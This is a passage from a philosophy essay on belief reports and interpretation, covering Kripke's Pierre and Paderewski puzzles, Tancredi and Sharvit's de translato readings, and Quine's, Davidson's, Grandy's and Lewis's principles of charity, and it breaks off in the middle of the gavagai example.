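A reporter can sometimes choose whose meaning of a word to use. Hal, who applies "prime" to any number that is one less than a cube, says that 26 is prime. On one reading of "Hal believes 26 is prime", the word "prime" has Hal's meaning. Tancredi and Sharvit call this reading *de translato*. Tiskin (2023), in *The Medium Is the Message?*, agrees with them that it is not simply quotation, and also allows for translation, so an English reporter could use "prime" in this way for a Hal who spoke only French.

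Reports like this are a problem for the standard analysis of belief, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka published in 1962. Hintikka held that someone believes that p if p is true in every possible world that fits all their beliefs. But 26 is not a prime number in any possible world. If Hal believes that it is, no world fits all his beliefs, so he counts as believing everything. If "prime" has Hal's meaning instead, "26 is prime" is true in every world. But then "377,933,066 is prime" is also true in every world, since that number is one less than the cube of 723. Hal therefore counts as believing this too, even if he has never thought about it.

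Tancredi and Sharvit replace possible worlds with inference. Roughly, a reporter can truly say "Hal believes that p" if there is some belief of Hal's from which the reporter could infer p, after accepting that belief for the sake of argument. The reporter may also use some beliefs of his own. The inference has this form:

1. P applies to a.
2. Everything that P applies to, Q applies to as well.
3. So Q applies to a.

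Premise 1 comes from the believer, and premise 2 can come from the believer or the reporter. The believer's contribution must also be necessary, because otherwise Hal would count as believing things that the reporter could work out without him.

On her test, Mary writes that 2+2 = 1+4 and that 1+4 = 7. A reporter can infer from these answers that 2+2 = 7, so "Mary believes 2+2 = 7" is true. Tancredi and Sharvit hold that "Mary believes 2+2 = 5" can also be true, because the reporter can combine her first answer with his own belief that 1+4 = 5. Mary would presumably reject the sentence "2+2 = 5", since she thinks the answer is 7. If Tancredi and Sharvit are right, a belief report can be true even though the believer would not assent to the words used to report the belief.

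To handle Hal, they mark each word with the condition that a particular person attaches to it. For Hal, "prime" means "one less than a cube", and for the reporter it means "having exactly two factors". The two readings of "Hal believes 26 is prime" then work out as follows:

- **Hal's meaning.** The reporter has to infer that 26 is one less than a cube. Hal believes exactly this, so the inference is immediate and the report is true.
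- **The reporter's meaning.** The reporter has to infer that 26 has exactly two factors. Hal's belief that 26 is one less than a cube would lead there only if every number that is one less than a cube had exactly two factors, and 26 itself does not, because its factors are 1, 2, 13 and 26. Hal also believes that 26 has exactly four factors, which is no help either. There is no suitable inference, so the report is false.

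This is why someone can say without contradiction that Hal believes 26 is prime but does not believe 26 is *prime*. Tancredi and Sharvit explain the difference by grammar. The first "prime" stays inside the clause after the verb, so it has Hal's meaning. The second moves out of that clause into the main sentence, so it has the reporter's meaning, although the word order we hear doesn't change.

The theory seems to partly support both Burge and Church in Watson's case. The reporter knows that anyone with an older brother has an older male sibling, so he can infer the "sibling" report from Watson's belief if he uses "sibling" with his own meaning. He can't make this inference if he uses the word with Watson's meaning, because he doesn't know what Watson takes it to apply to, and Watson may not have settled that himself.

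It does less to settle what Alma believes. Tancredi and Sharvit assume from the start that speakers can attach their own conditions to words, and they describe Hal as having a private meaning for "prime". A defender of the public account could say instead that Hal has the ordinary concept of a prime number but a false belief about which numbers are prime. Besides, on their theory the clause after "believes that" only has to follow from something the person believes, so even a true report may leave us unsure what that belief is.

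### Tiskin's criticisms

Tiskin admires the theory's flexibility but objects to how much silent movement it requires. Tancredi and Sharvit let almost any word move out of its clause, including a noun without the rest of its phrase. Linguists have found that grammar forbids many movements of this kind, and Tiskin notes that Sharvit co-wrote a 2014 paper collecting objections to such analyses.

Tiskin also gives an apparent counterexample to the movement analysis. Comrade Li still calls St Petersburg "Leningrad". He wants to visit the city where the cruiser *Aurora* is moored, but he doesn't know which city that is. Tiskin thinks "Comrade Li wants to visit Leningrad" can be true here, with "Leningrad" in Li's sense replacing Li's own description of the city. Tancredi and Sharvit allow such a substitution only for words that have moved, and those words take the reporter's meaning. Tiskin would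 leave the word where it is and mark it as replaceable by expressions that are equivalent in the context. He says the example depends on an intuition that others may not share.

Another objection is to Tancredi and Sharvit's decision to do without possible worlds. In "If every linguist lived by the sea, the world would be better", we can take "linguist" to mean the people who are actually linguists, not whoever would be a linguist in the imagined situation. Tancredi and Sharvit explain differences like this by asking whose language and beliefs are relevant, but this sentence doesn't describe anyone's beliefs. They could give a separate account of such sentences, but their theory would then be less unified. The objection matters for a general theory of meaning, but it doesn't affect what they say about Hal.

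Tiskin also remarks that the theory may require an unrealistic amount of knowledge about other people's idiolects. Tancredi and Sharvit partly anticipate this, suggesting that a hearer who doesn't know Hal's definition of "prime" can use what he says to narrow down what the word might mean for him. Burge later took a stricter view, quoted in *Interpretative Modesty*, that we can attribute a way of thinking to someone in a "that" clause only if we can think in that way ourselves. McCullagh replies that we can generally describe people as doing things we can't do, and he sees no good reason to make thinking an exception.

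According to Tiskin, hearers probably assume that the reporter and the believer use words in the same way unless something suggests otherwise, though he knows of no study that tests how readily people interpret a report using the believer's sense of a word. In Hal's case, the second half of the sentence suggests a difference. A reporter who has heard Hal say only that 7 is prime would have no reason to add it, since 7 is both a prime number and one less than a cube.

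## Can assent mislead when the speaker understands every word?

Alma and Hal each seem to give a word an unusual meaning, so anyone who notices this has a reason not to report their beliefs in their own words. Kripke describes two people, Pierre and Peter, who seem to give us no such reason. They use their words as the people around them do, they are sincere, and they have thought about what they are saying, but it is still very hard to say what they believe.

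### Pierre

Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. He hears about a distant city that he calls "Londres", as other French speakers do, and comes to accept the sentence "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to an ugly part of London, where nobody knows any French. He learns English by talking to his neighbours, without translation, and picks up "London" as the name of the city where they all live. He dislikes what he sees and sincerely says, "London is not pretty." He never realises that Londres is London, so he still insists in French, "Londres est jolie."

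To report Pierre's French beliefs in English, we need a principle of translation as well as the disquotation principle. Kripke's version is that if a sentence is true in one language, any translation of it into another language is true in that language. With a French counterpart of the disquotation principle, we can then reason as follows:

1. Pierre is a normal French speaker who sincerely and reflectively assents to "Londres est jolie".
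2. By the French disquotation principle, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true in French.
3. By the translation principle, "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true in English.
4. So Pierre believes that London is pretty.
5. Pierre is also a normal English speaker who sincerely and reflectively assents to "London is not pretty".
6. By the English disquotation principle, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

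Lines 4 and 6 give Pierre contradictory beliefs. We do not yet contradict ourselves by saying so, since people can hold conflicting beliefs. But we can suppose that Pierre is a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass. Logic alone still cannot show him that one of these beliefs must be false, because, as Kripke says, he "lacks information, not logical acumen".

In another version of the story, Pierre says in French only that if New York is pretty, London is too, and he still says in English that London is not pretty. Together, these two beliefs imply that New York is not pretty. Yet Pierre would commit a fallacy by drawing that conclusion while thinking that "Londres" and "London" might name different cities.

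The strengthened principle, under which a lack of assent shows a lack of belief, makes things worse:

7. Pierre is not reticent, and he is not disposed to assent to "London is pretty".
8. So Pierre does not believe that London is pretty.

Line 8 contradicts line 4, so we are contradicting ourselves. The contradiction arises even if Pierre has no view in English about London's looks. Kripke imagines that the neighbours rarely leave their district and think they have no right to an opinion about the whole city, and that Pierre shares their caution. Lines 5 and 6 then no longer apply, but lines 7 and 8 still do.

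It is hard to resolve the conflict between Pierre's beliefs by denying that he believes London is pretty. If we say he never believed it, we put every French speaker's beliefs in doubt. Kripke imagines Marie, who speaks only French and firmly says "Londres est jolie". Whether she believes it now can't depend on whether she will one day move to England and make Pierre's mistake. If we say instead that Pierre had the belief and lost it, he must have changed his mind, but he stands by everything he said in France.

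It is no easier to deny that Pierre believes London is not pretty. Suppose that an electric shock wiped out his French and his memories of France. He would then be just like his neighbours, and we would say that he believes what they believe about London. But a shock that only destroys memories can't give him a new belief, so he must already have believed that London is not pretty.

We can avoid the question by saying that Pierre believes the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and the city he calls "London" is not. Kripke grants that such a description can include all the relevant facts. But it doesn't settle whether Pierre believes that London is pretty.

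The puzzle also remains when Pierre associates the same facts with both names. In another version of Kripke's story, Pierre has never seen England, and under each name he knows that the city is the capital of England and that the Queen lives there in Buckingham Palace. He can still think that there are two cities if he also thinks that "Angleterre" and "England" name two countries and that "le Palais de Buckingham" and "Buckingham Palace" name two palaces.

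### Paderewski

We could try to block line 3 by refusing to translate names, and report instead that Pierre believes that Londres is pretty. Kripke finds this implausible, since "Londres" is the French name for London. He also describes a case that requires no translation from a foreign language.

Peter hears of a famous pianist called Paderewski and assents to "Paderewski had musical talent". Later he hears of a Polish nationalist leader and prime minister called Paderewski. Peter doubts that politicians are musical, so he concludes that these are two different men and assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent". They were the same man. The English disquotation principle alone then implies that Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent and also believes that he had none.

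Someone could object that "Paderewski" may be ambiguous in Peter's idiolect, so a reporter who repeats the name is covertly translating it into an idiolect in which it isn't. Kripke replies that this only restates the problem. When Peter had heard only of the pianist, he used the name like anyone else in that position, and we could repeat it without hesitation. The same would be true of his later use if he had never heard of the pianist.

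The strengthened principle is harder to apply to Peter than to Pierre, who accepts one sentence and not another. Peter assents to "Paderewski had musical talent" after a recital and rejects the same sentence after a lecture on Polish politics. If his refusal shows that he isn't disposed to assent, we contradict ourselves about him as we did about Pierre, but we don't if his assent after the recital is enough to show the disposition.

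Kripke uses these cases to question a standard argument about names. Jones, a normal English speaker, assents to "Cicero was bald" and "Tully was not bald", unaware that both names refer to the same Roman. If we could swap the names in reports of his beliefs, we would have to say that Jones contradicts himself. Many philosophers have concluded that we can't swap them. But we get the same absurd result about Pierre from translation and disquotation, and about Peter without swapping names. Kripke therefore thinks that we have no right to blame the swap in Jones's case. He compares those who do to a mathematician who refutes a hypothesis using an assumption that leads to contradiction by itself.

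### Is Pierre a normal speaker?

The disquotation principle covers only normal speakers, but we can't avoid the puzzle by denying that Pierre is one. He uses "London" for London as well as his neighbours do, and they have never heard the word "Londres". If a normal speaker had to know the French name, his neighbours wouldn't be normal speakers either.

We could require instead that a normal speaker never mistakes one thing for two. That would exclude Pierre and keep his neighbours, but the rule seems to have no justification except that it removes the puzzle. People can make this mistake without misunderstanding any word. Peter is the clearer example, because a French-English dictionary would correct Pierre's mistake, while Peter would need to learn more about Paderewski's life. Kemmerling (2006) accepts that Pierre is a normal speaker of both English and French. He concedes that Pierre may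 not be a normal bilingual, but Kripke's principles don't require him to be one.

Salmon's argument may also beg the question, but in the other direction. He defines a normal speaker of a language as someone who would normally take each commonplace sentence to express the proposition it expresses in that language. He then stipulates that Pierre is a normal speaker of both languages and is sincere by Salmon's strict definition, and it follows that Pierre has contradictory beliefs.

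Salmon considers the charge that such stipulations settle the matter in advance, and replies that none of them does so by itself. He is right, but together they do, so a critic can ask whether Kripke's story satisfies them all. Someone who thinks that Pierre grasps different propositions with "Londres est jolie" and "London is pretty" will say that it doesn't. Pierre is a normal speaker in the ordinary sense, but whether he is normal in Salmon's sense depends on what propositions are.

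These cases also differ from a misunderstanding like Alma's. To understand "fortnight" is to know how long a fortnight is, but you can understand "rabbit" or "London" without being able to recognise the same species or city whenever you meet it again. The difference isn't that Alma's case involves a common noun, since "rabbit" is one too. Kripke thinks someone who has learned what "doctor" and "médecin" mean will realise on reflection that they apply to the same people, even if nobody has ever translated one for him. But Pierre could learn "rabbit" and "lapin" in the ordinary way, from animals that people show him, and still wonder whether French and English rabbits are two similar species. An English speaker could wonder the same about furze and gorse, which are one plant.

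The boundary is not sharp, and Kripke wonders in a footnote whether a sufficiently bizarre story could cause trouble for "médecin" as well. Salmon (1989), in *Illogical Belief*, gives an example with true synonyms. Sasha learns "ketchup" and "catsup" from labels on bottles. He sees people put catsup on eggs at breakfast and ketchup on hamburgers at lunch, so he concludes that they are two condiments with similar tastes and names. By the standard Kripke applied to doctors and physicians, Sasha is confused about language. But he learned each word much as other people do, and his mistake looks more like Peter's than Alma's.

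### One proposition under two guises

Salmon accepts that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not. To explain how a rational person could do this, he says that belief involves a way of taking a proposition, or guise, as well as the believer and the proposition itself. You believe a proposition if you inwardly agree to it under at least one guise. You withhold belief from it, in Salmon's sense, if there is at least one guise under which you don't agree to it. So you can believe a proposition and withhold belief from it at the same time.

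Pierre agrees to the proposition that London is pretty when he meets it under a French guise. When he meets it again under an English guise, he fails to recognise it and rejects it. On this account, lines 1 to 6 are correct and line 8 is mistaken, because Pierre's refusal to assent to "London is pretty" shows only that he withholds belief under one guise.

Kripke objected that anyone can in principle notice and correct his own contradictory beliefs. Salmon answers that Pierre can know that he has both beliefs and that the two propositions contradict each other, without being able to put these pieces of knowledge together. He knows in French that he believes that London is pretty, but he sees in English that this proposition contradicts his other belief, and he doesn't realise that the proposition is the same in both languages. For the same reason, he fails to draw the conclusion about New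 York.

This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but it commits Salmon to some odd belief reports. In the comic-book story, Lois Lane doesn't know that the reporter Clark Kent is Superman. Salmon holds that she still believes that Clark Kent is Superman, because she believes that Superman is Superman and this is the same proposition. He says we are reluctant to say so because we habitually use belief reports to suggest how the believer takes the proposition, and we mistake this suggestion for part of the report's literal meaning.

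Salmon's account also covers Peter, but less neatly. We can usually identify a guise by the sentence the speaker would use, which is how we distinguish Pierre's "Londres est jolie" guise from his "London is pretty" guise. Salmon notes that this method fails for Paderewski, because Peter takes a single sentence in two ways. To convey which way Peter is taking it, a reporter has to add something, such as "the pianist".

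### Must a belief be possible?

The American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus replied to Kripke in 1981 that someone who assents to an impossibility does not thereby believe it. If she is right, Pierre does not believe that London and Londres are different cities, however firmly he says so, because a city can't be different from itself. He also doesn't believe that London is both pretty and not pretty. Salmon, by contrast, accepts that Pierre believes that London is pretty and London is not pretty, but not that he believes of any one city that it is both pretty and not pretty.

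Marcus's requirement does not remove the original puzzle. London could be pretty or not, so each of Pierre's two sentences describes something possible. The same is true of Peter's two sentences, so both pairs of beliefs meet the requirement. The requirement is also awkward for mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem could not have been false, so by Marcus's standard Church's sensible mathematician of 1954 did not believe that Fermat was wrong.

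### Refusing to infer a belief

Other philosophers think that we should not have inferred lines 4 and 6. According to Kemmerling, J. G. Moore argued in 1999 that we can't apply disquotation mechanically, because whether we may infer a belief from an assent depends on the context. This fits much of how we report beliefs. If Pierre's neighbours are discussing whether to take a walk through the city, they will naturally say that he believes that London is not pretty. After a recital, Peter's friends will say that he believes that Paderewski had musical talent.

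Kemmerling objects that the context need not change. We can ask what Pierre believes at the moment he says London is not pretty, while we know that he is also disposed to say the opposite in French. Someone who agrees with Moore could reply that we should first say what we want to know about Pierre. This seems reasonable, though it means Kripke's question has no answer until we have a further purpose in asking it.

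Kemmerling's own solution relies on the "other things being equal" condition he adds to the disquotation principle. Other things are not equal if we know that the speaker is also disposed to assent to a sentence that would normally show that he lacks the belief. Pierre's dispositions in French and English then cancel each other out as evidence. So his neighbours, who have never heard him speak French, may report that he believes London is not pretty, but readers of Kripke's story may neither report this nor deny it.

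This seems right about the evidence. If we learned that a friend praised a restaurant in French and criticised it in English, we would ask what she really thought before reporting either opinion. Kemmerling goes further and tentatively suggests that Pierre has neither belief. He argues that assenting to "London is not pretty" is the best possible way to express the belief that London is not pretty, so if Pierre can't express the belief even this way, he probably doesn't have it. Pierre can still believe that the city he lives in is not pretty.

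Pierre may still believe that London is pretty, even if the evidence that he does has become ambiguous. He believed this when he lived in France, and learning English gave him no reason to stop. Anyone who accepts Kemmerling's suggestion has to explain how Pierre lost the belief without changing his mind.

Kemmerling says instead that, on reflection, Peter should not assent to "Paderewski had musical talent" but should first ask which Paderewski we mean. If so, Peter's assent fails the condition that assent must be reflective. This reply works if someone asks Peter the question without context, but it works less well after a recital, when Peter has no doubt about which man people are discussing and so has no reason to ask.

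### What a name contributes to a report

In *Disquotation and Proper Names*, Jacobson-Horowitz (2005) examines a reply from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who splits Kripke's principle into two claims. The first is that sincere affirmation is very good evidence that the speaker believes the content she affirms. The second is that a reporter can state this content by repeating the speaker's words. Brandom accepts the first claim but denies that the second always holds for names.

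Brandom compares names with pronouns. In a story, "he" usually gets its reference from an earlier mention of someone. Brandom thinks each use of a name likewise belongs to a chain of earlier uses. Peter has joined two chains that both lead back to Paderewski, but he can't discover that they lead to the same man by logic or by thinking about what the name means. We already know that we can't always report what people believe by repeating their pronouns, so Brandom doesn't find it puzzling that we can't always do so by repeating their names.

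Jacobson-Horowitz objects that this explains Peter's ignorance but not ours. The reporter knows that both chains lead to one man, so nothing seems to stop her from using the man's name to report what Peter believes. Jacobson-Horowitz also points out that each of Peter's remarks is ordinary on its own. If disquotation fails for them, it would be a mystery how it could work for other remarks containing names.

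She concludes that disquotation never gives the full content of a belief that someone expresses with a name. When we use a name to report a belief, we usually care only about whom or what the belief is about, and we leave out how the believer thinks of that person or place. Both reports about Pierre can therefore be acceptable even though his beliefs don't contradict each other. She draws on the philosopher Brian Loar, who imagines that Pierre also comes to say "London is pretty" in English. Loar thinks that Pierre would then have two beliefs, as different in content as the belief that Paris is pretty and the belief that Rio is.

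The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck likewise holds that a belief report can be true even if the words after "believes that" don't state exactly what the person believes. This view handles Peter's case as easily as Pierre's, since it doesn't matter whether the speaker uses one name or two. Salmon keeps the idea that those words do state exactly what the person believes, by treating the way Pierre thinks of London as separate from the content of his belief.

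We can accept either view and still know little about what Peter will do. A friend who hears that Peter believes Paderewski had no musical talent might decide not to offer him a recording of Paderewski playing Chopin. But Peter may well be delighted with the recording, as long as nobody tells him that the pianist was once prime minister of Poland.

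## When does a strange assertion signal a difference of language?

Peter's friends had no warning that anything was wrong, because "Paderewski had no musical talent" is false but sensible people often say false things about musicians. When someone says something that hardly anyone could believe, however, the oddity itself gives the hearer a reason to ask whether the speaker is using words in the usual way. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, made this a maxim of translation, writing that a glaringly false assertion is "likely to turn on hidden differences of language".

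### Speakers who seem to accept a contradiction

The maxim comes from section 13 of the book, where Quine discusses how to translate words like "and" and "not". He imagines a linguist translating a language that nobody has translated before. She has no dictionary or interpreter, so she has to rely on what she can observe, including which sentences the speakers accept or reject when she asks them. Quine calls her task radical translation.

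He gives her a test for each word. An expression means "not" if adding it to any short sentence people accept produces one they reject, and adding it to any short sentence they reject produces one they accept. An expression means "and" if people accept two short sentences joined by it exactly when they accept both sentences separately. The test sentences must be short because long ones confuse people.

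Now suppose the linguist reports that her informants accept a sentence she translates as "p and not p":

1. If her "and" is right, they accept "p" and they also accept "not p".
2. If her "not" is right, people who accept "not p" reject "p".
3. So her informants both accept and reject "p".

If a translator has speakers sincerely assenting to a contradiction, she has probably mistranslated "and" or "not", unless the speakers are confused. Quine used this argument against the idea that some peoples have a "prelogical mentality", which the French anthropologist Lucien Lévy-Bruhl had proposed and later gave up. A careless translator can make anybody sound illogical. For example, someone could translate the Spanish "No hay nada" ("There is nothing") word for word and offer it as proof that Spaniards reject the law of double negation. A more careful translator would treat "no" and "nada" as two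 halves of one negative.

Quine thought we do the same with speakers of our own language. If we ask a friend whether she likes her job and she answers "Yes and no", we assume she is taking the question in two ways, rather than that she believes a contradiction. She may like the work, for example, but not the hours. We normally translate other English speakers' words into the same words, but here we make an exception.

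His reason is that, beyond a certain point, the other person is less likely to be silly than we are to have misunderstood them. We can't learn much from the maxim until we have some idea of both probabilities. If Alma is generally sensible and says that a fortnight lasts ten days, we have probably misunderstood a word. If a man who has told us for years that the moon landings were faked now says that the moon is hollow, he probably means it.

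### A ketch or a yawl?

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives an everyday example. Ketches and yawls are both sailing boats with a tall mast and a smaller one behind it. On a ketch the small mast stands in front of the rudder post, and on a yawl it stands behind. A ketch sails past, and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He evidently accepts the sentence "That boat is a yawl", but there are several things he could believe:

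- He uses "yawl" in the usual way and believes, falsely, that the boat is a yawl.
- He uses "yawl" for ketches and believes, truly, that the boat is a ketch.
- He uses "yawl" for any boat with two masts and believes, truly, that this one has two.

His assent fits all of these equally well. Whether he accepts the sentence depends on what he thinks the boat is like and on what the word means to him. Davidson calls holding a sentence true "the vector of two forces", and we observe only the combined result. If we assign the sentence a different meaning, we can still account for his assent by changing the belief we attribute to him.

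More sentences narrow the possible interpretations, but not to one. Suppose he adds, "On a yawl, the small mast stands behind the rudder post." That is true of yawls but not of ketches, so it counts against the idea that he uses "yawl" for ketches. We could save the idea by supposing that he also uses "behind" to mean "in front of". But then we would have to explain what he says about the person behind him in a queue, and we would soon be reinterpreting many of his other words. Such an interpretation is implausible, but his assents alone don't rule it out, so we need some principle for choosing between interpretations.

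### Four rules for interpreting a speaker

Davidson's answer is the principle of charity. We begin by assigning meanings so that the speaker's sentences are, in our opinion, true when he holds them true. The term comes from N. L. Wilson, who proposed that interpreters take a name to refer to whatever makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, defends a version of Wilson's rule and argues that it differs significantly from Quine's and Davidson's principles.

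According to Davidson, we can't work out what a stranger believes until we understand his words, and we can't understand his words until we know a good deal about what he believes. The only way to start is to assume that he agrees with us about most things, which Davidson calls charity. We can then make sense of particular disagreements. For example, we can say that your companion is wrong about the boat only if we take him to agree with us about masts and rudders.

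Davidson tells the interpreter to seek agreement with the speaker, while allowing for simplicity, the effects of the speaker's upbringing and errors that we can explain. Lander University's page on the principle divides his rule into two demands. We should look for logical consistency in the speaker's thoughts, and we should take him to be responding to the features of the world that we would respond to in similar circumstances.

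In *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), the American philosopher Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity, a rule of interpretation centred on explicable error. MDWiki's *Principle of humanity* states the rule in Daniel Dennett's words: we should attribute to a speaker "the propositional attitudes one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". Propositional attitudes are beliefs, desires and other states with a content. Under this rule, a mistake we would have made ourselves is no reason to reinterpret what a speaker says. An interpretation is harder to accept if it attributes to the speaker a true belief they had no way of acquiring.

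The British philosopher Timothy Williamson proposes that, other things being equal, we should prefer the interpretation under which the speaker knows more, rather than the one under which the speaker has more true beliefs. A lucky guess can be true without being knowledge, so it doesn't count in favour of an interpretation.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks a slightly different question. Suppose we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and how he would behave in other circumstances, but nothing yet about his mind. What do these facts tell us about his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words? Lewis proposes six constraints that the answer has to satisfy together:

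- **Charity.** Karl believes and wants what he ought to, given his life so far. We should credit him with the errors we would have made with his evidence and training.
- **Rationalisation.** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness.** He and the people he talks to share a convention of speaking truthfully. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl wants to say it only when there is a lion, believes there is one when he hears it, and thinks that the others do likewise.
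- **Generativity.** A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of all his sentences.
- **Manifestation.** What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes, unless he has some reason for deception or secrecy.
- **Triangle.** He has the same beliefs whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Manifestation is closely related to Kripke's strengthened disquotation principle. But Lewis doesn't think we should start from what Karl says. He objects that Davidson relies too heavily on the sentences a speaker accepts, and pays too little attention to the rest of his behaviour and to language as a social practice. Lewis would first work out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything Karl does and the evidence he has had, treating his speech as just more behaviour. He would then use these attitudes to work out what Karl's words mean.

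Lewis is asking what makes an interpretation correct, whether or not anyone could discover it. He is not giving practical advice, since nobody will ever know all the physical facts about another person.

### The same boat in fog

Suppose your companion calls a ketch a "yawl", although he has good eyesight and a clear view of its small mast. Davidson thinks it is more plausible that he uses "yawl" in an unusual way than that he has misjudged where the mast is. Grandy's rule supports the same conclusion because we would have seen that the boat was a ketch if we had been in your companion's place, and Williamson's rule supports it because your companion is in a good position to know that it is one.

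Now suppose that fog hides the stern, so he can see two masts but not the rudder post. He has sailed in this harbour for years, and nearly all the two-masted boats he has seen here were yawls. Again he says, "Look at that handsome yawl," and again the boat is a ketch. If we have never heard him use the word before, the rules support different conclusions.

If we simply maximise the truth of what the speaker says, we should conclude that he uses "yawl" either for ketches or for any boat with two masts, since he is right on both interpretations. If we follow Grandy, we should assume he means by "yawl" what we do and has made a mistake, which isn't strange because we would have taken the boat for a yawl too.

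We should interpret the speaker in the way that credits him with the most knowledge, which means supposing that he uses "yawl" for any boat with two masts. He can see that this boat has two. If he used "yawl" to mean "ketch", he would be right only by luck.

Lewis would first consider what your companion is likely to believe. Given the fog and his years in the harbour, your companion likely believes that the boat has two masts and is probably a yawl. What he means by "yawl" depends largely on how the people he talks to use the word. If they use it for yawls and expect one another to do the same, he has made an ordinary mistake. If everyone at his sailing club calls any two-masted boat a yawl, he has said something true.

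Maximising only truth gives the worst result, since we would conclude that a man uses a word unusually when he just couldn't see through fog. Davidson avoids this by allowing for explicable error, and in this case he and Grandy would probably agree. Williamson's rule also looks odd when we apply it to one remark, but it is meant for everything a person thinks. If your companion knows many other things about yawls in particular, we would fail to credit them with that knowledge if we took "yawl" to mean any boat with two masts. The rules can still give different interpretations when applied to everything a person thinks, because a person can have many beliefs that are true by luck or false for good reasons.

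Grandy's rule is also hard to apply, because we have to imagine ourselves in the speaker's circumstances and it isn't clear how much of the speaker himself to include. Lewis admits a similar problem, since Karl's upbringing may have affected his evidence, how he draws conclusions from it, and what he wants. He may have learned to be wary of hasty generalisations, for example, or to enjoy raw eel. Lewis therefore asks only that Karl's ways of reasoning and basic values be approximately like ours.

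### When the disagreement is real

If we reinterpret people whenever we think they are badly wrong, we will never find that anyone seriously disagrees with us, and we will never learn from them that the mistake is ours.

Quine sometimes accepted translations that attribute startling beliefs to people. A linguist might translate a sentence that a whole community firmly believes as "All rabbits are men reincarnate". Quine thought this was a bold step, justified only if avoiding it would make her dictionary and grammar much more complicated. In another of his examples, certain islanders are said to call pelicans their half-brothers. We could instead translate their word as "half-brother or totem associate", and what they say would no longer seem odd. But if they really believe they share a parent with the pelicans, this translation would hide that belief.

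Quine was less willing to find real disagreement about logic. If someone proposes a logic whose laws seem to contradict ours, we suspect that they have given new meanings to old words such as "or", "not" and "all". His explanation is that we learn these words only from the sentences in which people use them. Someone who drops a logical law changes the truth values of so many of these sentences that nothing is left to fix what the words mean.

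A difference of language is a plausible explanation when a logician says that some contradictions are true. In standard logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the logician would have to change other laws as well to avoid accepting every sentence. Quine expected that we would then find a way to read the logician's system as free of contradictions.

It is less plausible for someone who rejects only a few applications of a law. One of Williamson's examples, which Smokrovic discusses, is the logician Vann McGee. McGee offered counterexamples to modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "q" from "if p, then q" and "p". Before the American presidential election of 1980, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, and another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. People had good reason to accept both of these sentences:

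- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
- A Republican will win.

It follows by modus ponens that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But this seems wrong, because if Reagan lost, Carter would almost certainly win. Many logicians think McGee has misdescribed the example. But he is hardly using "if" in a private sense, since the example is convincing only to readers who understand the sentences as he does. Saying that he must mean something else by "if" would avoid his argument without finding anything wrong with it.

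Quine's contrast between "bachelor" and "momentum" can help distinguish the cases. We learn "bachelor" mainly through its connection with "unmarried man", and without that connection people would have little reason to use the word in the same way. "Momentum" is connected to the rest of physics in many ways. Physicists once defined it as mass times velocity, but if one of them revised mechanics so that this was no longer true, his colleagues would probably see a new theory and not a new meaning. "Fortnight" is more like "bachelor", so Alma's neighbours have good reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

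### Can someone reject "Every vixen is a vixen"?

Williamson invented two fluent English speakers, Peter and Stephen, who understand and reject "Every vixen is a vixen", a sentence that seems impossible to reject if you understand it. (This Peter is not Kripke's.) Notes on Williamson from the University of Notre Dame (2011) give the two speakers' reasons.

Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F. He also believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes. If there are no foxes, there are no vixens, so he concludes that "Every vixen is a vixen" is false.

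Stephen has a theory of vagueness. He thinks there could be a borderline vixen, perhaps a distant ancestor of the modern fox. "It is a vixen" would be neither true nor false of this animal, and on his view "If it is a vixen, it is a vixen" would be neither true nor false as well. He won't accept "Every vixen is a vixen" as true, because it covers this animal too.

Quine's maxim would lead us to look for a hidden difference of language, but it is hard to find one that helps. Even if Peter uses "every" to mean "every, and there is at least one", the sentence is still true, because there are vixens, and he is still wrong to reject it. To explain his mistake we have to mention his belief that there are no foxes, and then we don't need a special meaning of "vixen". In Stephen's case a special meaning of "vixen" wouldn't help at all, because he would say the same about "Every heap is a heap".

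Williamson uses Peter and Stephen against the view that understanding a sentence can require accepting it. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* describes his target as the strict view that nobody can understand certain sentences without assenting to them. Smokrovic defends a weaker connection, on which normal reasoners have a spontaneous disposition to accept the simplest logical steps and sentences like the one about vixens, and having this disposition is part of understanding them. Peter and Stephen could have the disposition but override it for the sake of a theory.

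The weaker view fits how we would deal with them. If a stranger denied that every vixen is a vixen, we would at first suppose that he had misheard us or didn't know the word. Once he told us about the conspiracy, we would realise that he had understood. A dictionary wouldn't persuade Peter that foxes exist, but it would probably change Alma's mind, because she has no such theory about fortnights.

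Peter and Stephen also seem to satisfy Kripke's conditions. They use the words in a standard way, they are sincere, and they have thought about the matter more than most people. By the disquotation principle, then, Peter believes that not every vixen is a vixen. This belief is startling, but he can explain his reasons for it.

### Is there always a right answer?

Quine argued that sometimes no evidence could show which interpretation of a speaker is correct, and that in such cases there is no fact about which one is. If he was right, the rules for choosing an interpretation matter more than they would if further evidence could always decide.

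His best-known example is the word "gavagai", which the linguist's informants accept whenever a rabbit is in view. She could translate it as "rabbit" or as "rabbit stage", meaning a brief slice of a rabbit's life, since a rabbit stage is in view whenever a rabbit is. To test which is right by pointing to a rabbit twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as before, she needs the native expression for "is the same as". If she translates some expression that way, her informants' answers will suggest that gavagais are rabbits, but the same answers will suggest that they are rabbit stages if she translates it as "is a stage of the same animal as".

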